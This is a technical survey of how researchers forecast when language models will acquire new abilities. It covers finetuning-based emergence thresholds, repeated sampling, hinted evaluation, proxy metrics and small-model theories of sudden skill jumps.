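Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, comes a little closer to the case of interest by looking at competition problems that a model rarely solves (at most 25 times in 256 attempts). The study covers 18 training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Runs by different groups on the same base model largely improved on the same problems. The gains had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two base models. Labels such as topic and number of solution steps explained about 2% of the predictable variation.

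So the problems that further training can fix depend heavily on the base model. This would be expected if training brings out abilities the model already has, but equally if it teaches the problems the model is closest to learning. Some of the gain also came from better formatting, because one of the base models often failed to finish with an answer in the required form. Measurements available before training, including a larger model's success rate on each problem, accounted for only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other.

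The choice of finetuning examples also complicates forecasts. Wang and Heckel finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four datasets. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. The emergence law accounts for the number of examples but not their content. Two forecasters using different sets of solutions could therefore observe different thresholds at 1,000 examples, and their curves might not meet at the few-shot end. Snell and colleagues used one source of examples per benchmark, so their results can't show how much the choice of source matters.

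### Finetuned scores follow pretraining loss

In 2025 the Tübingen group that ran the 56-model study proposed making such finetuning a standard part of testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same task-specific finetuning before ranking them on each of 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

Finetuning raised the average agreement between benchmarks' model rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. This means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without finetuning and 88% with it.

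The loss result is more useful for forecasting. Zhang and colleagues also ranked most of the models by their loss on recent Wikipedia articles, measured per byte to allow for different tokenizers. The table shows how well that ranking agrees with the ranking on each of three benchmarks, first for the models as released and then for models finetuned for each test, including the Wikipedia one.

| Benchmark | Agreement as released (τ) | Agreement after finetuning (τ) |
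|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| CoLA | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Among base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, loss before finetuning also predicted the finetuned rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78 across three kinds of text and all 24 benchmarks. This result supports plotting finetuned scores against pretraining loss, and it covers models from different developers, which the OpenLLaMA experiments did not. Among instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, so base models are the better choice for forecasting.

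These averages may be somewhat too favorable, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where finetuning had odd results, for instance failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The results also fit both explanations of the threshold. A model with lower loss may know more before finetuning, or it may learn more from the same examples.

### When longer pretraining makes finetuning worse

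The emergence law assumes that a model with lower pretraining loss will do at least as well after finetuning on the same data. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before finetuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after finetuning it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks.

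This appears to happen because longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to models with 15 to 90 million parameters and found that it did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. The benefits of further pretraining outweigh this growing damage at first, but the damage can eventually outweigh the benefits.

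If this happened to the strongest checkpoints in an emergence forecast, their finetuned scores would be lower than their loss would predict. Those checkpoints matter most on the smallest subsets, where weaker ones show no rise in score. The fitted threshold there would probably shift to a lower loss, and the forecast would predict that the ability would emerge later than it actually does.

Lower learning rates reduce the damage but also limit what the model can learn. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each task, longer pretraining still harmed performance on two classification tasks. On GSM8K, it worsened only the model's predictions of general web text, not its loss on mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a similar problem with much larger models. Finetuning at their usual rate lowered the accuracy of several newer ones, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma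 7B, so they cut the rate to a tenth.

This effect probably didn't distort the OpenLLaMA forecasts. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2,500 pretraining tokens per parameter, while the 3B OpenLLaMA model was trained on only about 330. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. They don't show that the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters, but if it is, forecasts from newer small models are riskier. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

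### Which explanation fits which task

For MMLU, the evidence favours the view that finetuning reveals an ability the model already has, though it may first have to teach the model to connect an answer with its letter. CommonsenseQA is also multiple choice, so the same explanation may account for part of its threshold, but none of these studies compares formats on that benchmark.

CoLA is a plausible case of revealing for another reason. A model that predicts text well should already assign higher probability to acceptable sentences than to garbled ones, so it mainly needs to learn to turn that difference into a yes or no. That would explain why finetuning moved the CoLA threshold so far, but it is an inference from the nature of the task that nobody has tested directly.

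GSM8K probably involves both. The models that improved with almost no new information could already do a good deal of mathematics. For models still near zero, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from newly learned steps. The same uncertainty applies to the APPS forecast, because the LLaMA 2 models also started near zero.

If finetuning mostly reveals an ability the model already has, the ability's few-shot threshold depends heavily on whether the pretraining data includes anything like the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones finetuned on 64,000 examples, using only their compute and accuracy. It was right about 52% of the time on both MMLU and GSM8K, which is close to chance. A developer who adds test-like material to the pretraining data might therefore reach the MMLU threshold with roughly 17 times less compute, the reduction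 that finetuning achieved. That is about four times the longest lead in the OpenLLaMA forecasts, so a forecast that was accurate for the old training data could still come far too late for the next model.

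## Other ways to get a signal from models that still fail

Finetuning is one way to help a model that fails a test. A forecaster can also let the model attempt each question thousands of times, show it part of the solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. The forecaster measures how performance depends on the amount of help and the model's scale, then uses that relationship to predict how a larger model would do without help.

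Van Adrichem and colleagues set out three conditions for this to work. With no help, the test must be the original one. Accuracy must rise in a regular way as the amount of help increases, and also as models get stronger at any given amount of help.

Some kinds of help are useless for forecasting. Suppose the tester supplies the correct answer to a random share H of the questions. A model with unaided accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H) × a. If H is 0.5, two models that never succeed unaided both score 50%, even if one is close to learning the task and the other is far from it. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that helped scores can't improve a forecast if the effect of the help depends only on the model's unaided score. Useful help has to leave part of the task to the model, so that a model with partial knowledge benefits more.

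### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, keep the original questions but allow many more attempts at each. In their method, PassUntil, the model answers each question repeatedly, with some randomness so that its answers vary, until r answers pass an automated check. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at 10,000 for programming problems and 100,000 for other tasks.

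A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which is 20 attempts at p = 5%, 1,000 at 0.1%, and 100,000 at 0.001%. One success gives only a rough estimate of p, because the relative error after r successes is typically about 1/√r. Estimating the rate on one question to within about 10% therefore takes roughly 100 successes, or 100/p attempts. With r = 1 the estimate is also too high on average, since a lucky early success produces a very large value. For a question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the average estimate is about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts and r is at least 2, removes this bias.

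These tiny success rates let the forecaster fit a curve that a row of zeros can't support. Hu and colleagues start from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match and get

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. As with exact match, plotting log(−ln(success rate)) against log N should then give a straight line.

To test it, they trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. They forecast the success rate of the 2.4B model from the six smaller ones. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, Date Understanding tests simple reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie tests whether a model can name the film that a string of emojis describes.

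| Task | Training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting a separate curve to each question helps because performance improves with model size much faster on some questions than on others. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5B model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5B model reached 0.8%. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the reference answer.

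The first row is the paper's best-known result, a relative error of 0.05%. That precision was probably lucky, since the same procedure missed by 2.9% on HumanEval in the mixed series and by 19% on Emoji Movie. The forecasts also covered a short range, as the 2.4B model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the 1.5B one. None of them predicted a change from near-total failure to competence. On HumanEval, the fitted curve gives the 1.5B code model a success rate of 4.4%, or about seven problems solved at the first attempt, so an ordinary test would already have shown some ability. On the other two tasks, the target model still failed more than 99% of the time.

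PassUntil works only if lucky guesses are very rare, which rules out multiple-choice tests. Even Emoji Movie allowed some lucky guesses, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the film's title. Small and large models produced titles such as "Big" and "Ted" about equally often by chance, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions.

### When the curve accelerates

Measuring small success rates accurately doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success exceeded the formula's predictions by more and more as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the success curves are uncertain.

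A common explanation for sudden jumps is that the task takes several steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this would have the opposite effect on their plot. If each step follows the formula at its own rate, the slowest step increasingly limits the whole task, and success grows more slowly than the formula predicts. They suggest instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that the best one determines its success. In an invented example, route A succeeds with probability e^(−7 × N^(−0.1)) and route B with probability e^(−20/N).

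| Relative size N | Route A | Route B | Success rate of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 8 | 0.34% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

A forecaster who measured sizes 1 and 2 perfectly would see only route A and predict 0.5% at size 16. More sampling wouldn't help, because route B doesn't affect the results at those sizes. Hu and colleagues found that a two-route formula fits their accelerating curves, but describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

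Pass@k, a more common way to use repeated attempts, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated each doubling of k as one more unit of help and extrapolated back to a single attempt. This generally worked better than fitting a curve to ordinary scores, but worse than using their hints. They also found that pass@k can change which of two weak models looks better. Among seven models that scored 3% or less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the ranking by pass@50 was almost unrelated to the ranking by average accuracy.

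### Separating easy questions from hard ones

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) look for a signal in multiple-choice tests by sorting the questions according to how well models below the threshold answer them, then tracking performance on the easy and hard groups separately.

Their score for a question is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the right option, divided by the total it gives all the listed options. The score ignores how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. They applied it to 56 models on MMLU and five tasks from BIG-Bench. On hard questions, scores fell as training compute grew and then recovered. On easy questions, they rose, fell, and then climbed steadily from around the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Below that point, the two trends roughly cancelled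 each other out, so the average looked flat.

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn something that pushes them toward wrong answers. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without "doesn't".

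Part of the pattern could instead come from how the questions were sorted. Small models are biased towards option A, so questions whose answer is A would tend to land in the easy group. As that bias grew stronger, scores would rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones even if the models learned nothing about the subjects. Wu and Lo's two MMLU examples fit this explanation, since the easy one's answer is A and the hard one's is D. Two questions are weak evidence, but comparing the correct letters across the groups would be a simple check.

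The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method uses only models below the threshold. It fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extends both to larger models and averages them. A straight line fitted to the same weak models then converts the average score into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the coming rise, which an S-curve fitted directly to accuracy missed. It also captured the acceleration on an arithmetic test better than the S-curve.

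This is less of a forecast than it seems, because Wu and Lo chose the threshold by eye from a plot that included the stronger models. They also chose a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions because they had already seen the curves' shapes. Someone forecasting before the rise would not have this information. A fifth-degree polynomial can also swing sharply just beyond the data. Wu and Lo plot the three test cases but give no error figures, so the method's accuracy is hard to compare with that of other methods.

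### Three kinds of hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues give the model part of a worked solution and control how much it gets. In truncation, the prompt contains the first part of the solution, and the hint level H is the fraction shown. In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out, and H is the share left visible. The solutions omit the final answer so that the model can't copy it.

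The third kind of hint, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a raw score (a logit) for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Logit mixing combines the scores of the two models:

mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

Suppose the weak model gives the right token a probability of 10% and a wrong one 90%, while the teacher does the reverse. Before any adjustment for randomness, the mixture gives the right token a probability of 25% at H = 0.5, 50% at H = 1 and 90% at H = 2.

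The main tests used GSM8K and the Delphi models, a series of openly available models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved only 0.5% to 2% of the problems. When given half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs solved more than 7%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula, the floored sigmoid, to all the models and hint levels together:

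accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard S-curve. A and B are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and F is a floor on accuracy. Because C and H are added inside the brackets, a given increase in the hint has the same effect on the curve as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. The emergence law similarly assumes that finetuning shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

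In a hypothetical test with A = 90%, B = 0, F = 2%, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = −47, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as using ten times as much compute.

| Hint level | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²¹ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs | 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original test) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 24.2% | 65.8% | 85.7% |

A forecaster with only the two smallest models would see both score 2% on the original test. From the hinted scores, the forecaster can work out how much compute each hint replaces. The 10²¹ model with a full hint should score the same as a 10²³ model with none, so the forecast for the 10²³ model without a hint is 24.2%.

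Real results follow this pattern only approximately. When fitted to all the available models, the formula had an average error of 3.1 percentage points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Van Adrichem and colleagues point to earlier work by Andy Jones on programs that play board games, in which changing the size of the board shifted the curve of performance against compute without changing its shape.

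### How well the hinted forecasts did

The most impressive forecast used logit mixing on the Delphi models. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K accuracy of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which saw the reference solution and had to solve the problem another way.

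These forecasts were much less accurate with only one training run at each size. The extra runs take little compute compared with the target model, since three runs at 10²⁰ FLOPs use 0.3% as much as one at 10²³. Testing took more work than usual because each model attempted 256 problems 32 times at each of 29 hint levels, producing about 240,000 solutions.

Written hints also gave useful forecasts, but mainly when the researchers averaged the results from masking and truncation. When the target Delphi model had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking alone underestimated accuracy and truncation alone overestimated it. The average did well because the errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark. Weak models made poor use of truncated solutions. No Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs scored above 12%, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except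 the final answer.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested released models from the Qwen and Gemma families on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam. Across these and the Delphi models, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 with ordinary S-curves. Part of that gap arises because an S-curve forecasts poorly when it has almost nothing to fit. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32B model would score nearly 100% on AIME, but the model scored 12%. The averaged hint forecast was off by 3 points.

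A cruder rule would also have beaten the S-curve. Four of the five target models in the main comparisons had accuracies between about 11% and 26%, so a guess of 18% for each would have been within 8 points of all four. That guess depends on hindsight, but it suggests that 21 points is easy to beat. The main comparisons also leave out families in which no model ever succeeds, so, like the OpenLLaMA experiments, they don't show how often the method predicts a rise that never happens.

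The same hint level can help some models more than others. When the researchers used a larger Qwen2.5 model as the teacher for others in its family, smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models gave their top tokens less of a lead, so the teacher's scores changed the top choice more often. At H = 1, when the teacher's top token differed from the model's, the teacher's token ended up first 51% of the time for the 0.5B model and 37% for the 7B model. Rescaling the teacher's scores reduced the forecasting error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, though the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

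The need for correct solutions may be the hardest limit to overcome. GSM8K includes them, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had to generate them with much stronger models than the ones they were studying. They kept only the exam questions for which they could produce a correct solution. A developer forecasting an ability that no model yet has would need human experts to write the solutions. To use logit mixing, the developer would also need another way to make the teacher competent, such as showing it those solutions.

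### Forecasting coding agents

Part of a successful attempt can also serve as a hint for an agent. *Before They Can Solve* takes coding tasks that fully trained agents have solved and reruns each task's tests after every change to the code. The decisive step is the first change that makes the tests pass. The paper then gives an untuned model the record of the attempt up to that point and evaluates the model in three ways.

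- How much probability does it give to the successful edit, measured per byte of text?
- Can it pick that edit out of four, when the other three fail the task's tests?
- If it writes several edits of its own, does at least one pass?

Ten untuned models took these tests on records from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding tasks. Their rankings had correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 with the rankings of the fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on HumanEval had a correlation of −0.39 with the later results. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten models, and a measured correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.97. The probability test's correlation fell to 0.92 when the researchers scored every step instead of only the decisive one.

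The set-up resembles truncation, since the model sees most of a solution and has to supply the rest. But each task has only one hint level, so a forecaster can't extrapolate from several levels to the full task. This makes the tests better for choosing between models than for predicting a success rate.

Untuned models usually fail whole coding tasks, but Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got much better results by giving them a small amount of help. Each model received the first three steps of another agent's attempt, which had been checked to make sure they didn't reveal the solution, and continued from there in a format similar to an ordinary text log. The researchers also intervened once if the model repeated itself or tried to submit without changing any code. Six untuned models solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified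 problems per attempt.

On a sample of 100 problems, one Qwen3.5 model solved 33% when it wrote its actions in the log format, but 4% when it had to use JSON, a strict data format. An agent's score of zero can therefore reflect unfamiliar formatting more than an inability to program, much as lettered answer options hide what small models know on MMLU. Extrapolating from the JSON scores would predict when models learn to handle JSON rather than when they learn to program.

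Qin and colleagues also followed one of their own models through pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage when they added text resembling agent records and trained it on longer passages. Nobody could have forecast this rise from earlier checkpoints without knowing about the planned change in training.

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, use repeated sampling to judge how much a model can still gain from training after pretraining. They measure the gap between how often the model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts and how often it does so in a single attempt. A large gap means the model can solve many problems but doesn't do so reliably. Late in the pretraining of a 2.5-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy kept rising while the gap shrank, and later checkpoints gained little from further training for agent tasks. The gap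 could help a developer decide when to stop pretraining, though it doesn't predict what a larger model will do.

### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric measures how well a model follows an expert's solution, without requiring the model to write its own. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* builds 80 of them by combining ten basic measures with eight weighting schemes. One basic measure, for example, is whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. The weighting schemes give more or less importance to certain tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is uncertain. The metrics take very little compute because the model only has to process the solution once.

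Proxy metrics work well for comparing models or datasets. On unfamiliar benchmarks, a combination of them ranked the 18 reasoning models mentioned earlier with an average correlation of 0.81, against 0.36 for loss on web text. Another experiment compared 25 pretraining datasets by measuring one metric on models trained with about 0.001% of the compute of the 1B target models. For more than 85% of the pairs of datasets, the metric correctly predicted which would produce the better 1B model. Benchmark scores required about 10,000 times as much compute to give equally good results.

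The evidence for forecasting accuracy is thinner. In the 18-fold extrapolation described earlier, proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute, but they were the most accurate method on only five of the ten benchmarks. Their errors on MMLU and CommonsenseQA were only 0.1 and 0.4 points. However, all the checkpoints came from one training run of a 7B model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curves hold across model sizes. The best metric also varied by task, and the forecaster has to choose it before seeing the later results.

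A proxy metric may improve smoothly even when every available model is at chance, but the forecaster still needs some models with real successes to learn how the metric translates into accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem with a similar two-step forecast, which first predicted the Delphi models' loss on worked solutions and then converted it into GSM8K accuracy. When fitted only to the small models, the method predicted almost no successes and was 16 to 24 points too low. The forecaster can fit the conversion on stronger models from other developers, but there may be no such models for an ability at the frontier.

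### Comparing the methods

No study has compared finetuning and hints on the same models. Van Adrichem and colleagues discuss the finetuning method only as related work and do not test it. The published results are also hard to compare because the methods predict different things. Snell and colleagues forecast a threshold and measure the error in nats, while the hint, sampling and proxy methods predict a particular model's accuracy.

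The same mistake can be large when measured in compute and zero when measured in percentage points. In the invented hint example, suppose the forecaster places the whole curve half an order of magnitude too far to the right, so that every level of ability appears to need about three times too much compute. The forecast for the 10²³ model would be 11% instead of 24%, but the forecast for the 10²¹ model would still be right, because both curves are at the 2% floor there. A threshold forecast would have the same threefold error in both cases. The floored sigmoid also implies a threshold, where the S-curve rises above F, so a future study could score both methods the same way.

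For now, hints have the strongest evidence for forecasting far ahead, but the thousandfold result comes from one benchmark and one family of models.

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it has worked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Access to the model's parameters, often hundreds of training examples or more, and dozens of short training runs | 1.9 to 4.3 times in training compute, to the start of the rise | Leaving out some of the data can ruin the forecast, and a change in pretraining data can move the threshold |
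| Repeated sampling | An automatic check of each answer, very few lucky guesses, and about 1/p attempts per success | About 2.5 times in training compute | The cost becomes too high at very low success rates, and some curves accelerate beyond the range measured |
| Hints | Correct worked solutions, several training runs per size, and for logit mixing a teacher with the same tokenizer | 1,000 times in training compute on GSM8K, and about 20 times in parameters for Qwen2.5 on AIME | Very weak models can't use written hints, and a teacher may help some models more than others |
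| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions, the model's token probabilities, and some accuracy scores above chance | 18 times in training compute within one run | The best metric varies by task, and if all models are at chance there is nothing to link it to accuracy |

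## Small-model experiments and theory: what produces a jump

The forecasting methods described so far extend a curve fitted to measurements, and they work only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Whether it does depends on what makes an ability appear. Researchers study this mostly in small models, because they can control the training data, repeat a run hundreds of times and examine the finished model's internal workings.

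### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its individual skills appear abruptly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or the rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most often useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law:

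p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Here p_k is the share of predictions that the k-th most useful quantum improves. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a model that has learned the first n of them has a loss of

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L_∞ is the loss with all the quanta learned. This is a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

Suppose a skill helps with one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. Learning it lowers the overall loss by 0.00002 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve, but the score on a test of that skill could go from zero to nearly perfect.

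To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following the assumed power law. As the researchers increased the training data from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss fell smoothly, but the networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that ordinary text has the same structure, because the researchers built that structure into the data.

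Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Their model assumes that every skill, or "quantum", takes up the same number of parameters and takes the same number of examples to learn. With α = 0.083, the value they measured for the Pythia models, a skill ten times rarer than one the model has just learned would require ten times as much data and about 8.4 times as many parameters, or roughly 84 times the compute. The forecaster would have to recognize which passages use the skill, which is easy for three-digit addition and much harder for deception.

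The order of learning may also be less simple than the model assumes. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some skills probably depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Its forecasts of when a skill appears would therefore probably be too late. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same model to training with limited text, and assumes that repeating text doesn't add new rare skills.

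### Tasks that need several skills at once

An ability may also appear suddenly because the task requires several skills together. If the skills fail independently, the success rate is the product of their reliabilities. Exact-match scoring of long answers is a special case in which each token counts as a separate skill. In this invented example, a task requires skills A to D.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Whole task |
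|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 40% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 69.0% |

Between the first two models, A, B and C each improve by 20 points, but the score on the whole task hardly changes. A forecaster who tested the skills separately would see this progress and that D was the weak point. A forecaster who didn't know the task required D would multiply the scores on the other three and expect 61% from model 3, which scores 24.5%.

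Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed something similar in small image generators. Their images showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The generators trained on four of the eight combinations and then had to draw the others. They learned to draw combinations one change away from the training images after about 20 passes through the data. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which was two changes away, appeared suddenly at about the 40th pass. The average of the scores for shape, size and colour rose fairly steadily, but their product jumped. This was partly because multiplying the scores made the rise sharper, and partly because the generator was slow to learn to change the colour.

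They also give a formula for the timing. If a model has probability p of learning each skill at every step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1%, the model reaches a 50% chance of having a single skill after 69 steps, all of ten skills after 269, and all of a hundred after 495. Requiring more skills also makes the rise look sharper on the logarithmic axis that most plots of emergence use. To raise the chance from 10% to 90%, the total number of steps must grow about 22-fold for one skill, but less than twofold for a hundred.

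Composition cannot explain every jump, because Hu and colleagues found tasks on which success accelerated faster than a chain of required steps would allow. Finetuning also does not always supply a missing skill. When Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator on images whose properties were hard to separate, it drew triangles where it should have drawn circles, and finetuning on the missing combinations did not correct this. If a weak language model had learned such a wrong rule, finetuning might not move its threshold at all, and there would be no shift for the emergence law to extrapolate.

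Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, expect combinations of skills to emerge more gradually. They assume that each passage of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss, the loss above the unavoidable minimum. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves excess loss. Arora and Goyal prove that the competence they can guarantee on pairs of skills after this increase equals what they could guarantee on single skills before it. A second tenfold increase extends the same guarantee to groups of four.

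Each step takes about 100 times as much compute, but these are lower bounds on progress, so real progress may be faster. Because there are far more combinations of skills than any training text could contain, the result also implies that models learn to combine skills they have never seen together. But the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within a specialized area such as mathematics, so forecasters can't use it to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

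### When separate facts join up

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares learning to percolation, the process by which a network becomes connected as it gains links at random. At first the network has only small clusters. Past a critical number of links, one cluster quickly grows to cover much of it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". Entities and properties belonged to ten classes, and an entity could only have properties from its own class. Each pairing of an entity with a property in the training text acts as a link between them. If the text describes a man as tall, and mentions both a man and a lawyer walking, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall", so the model could infer that a lawyer can be tall. Once links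 join most of a class into one cluster, the model could judge whether pairings it has never seen are allowed.

In percolation theory, the critical number of links between E entities and K properties is about √(E × K). With 100 entities and 10,000 properties, that is about 1,000 links out of a million possible pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore delay the rise in a model's ability to match entities with valid properties by a factor of two. When Lubana and colleagues trained models on languages with different numbers of properties, this ability did begin to rise at a point proportional to √K.

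The theory did worse at predicting when the models would learn to unscramble shuffled sentences, a task that relies on this knowledge. For sentences describing an entity's properties, that ability appeared at a point proportional to K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The theory thus predicted how the delay would grow for the underlying knowledge, but not for the task that a forecaster would probably care about.

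The order of learning may be more useful. The model mastered the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards its scores jumped on unscrambling and on another sentence-building task. A forecaster who knew which structure a group of tasks depended on could test for it directly and get some warning of jumps on all of them.

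### When the outcome depends on the random seed

Training runs of the same size can end differently, though each of these accounts treats the jump as happening at a particular scale. A run's random seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

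At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, much as scores do in a typical plot of emergence. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually, as did their average score, except from two layers to three, where high-scoring runs appeared quite suddenly. So a model may be large enough to learn an ability even if it is much smaller than the size at which most runs learn it.

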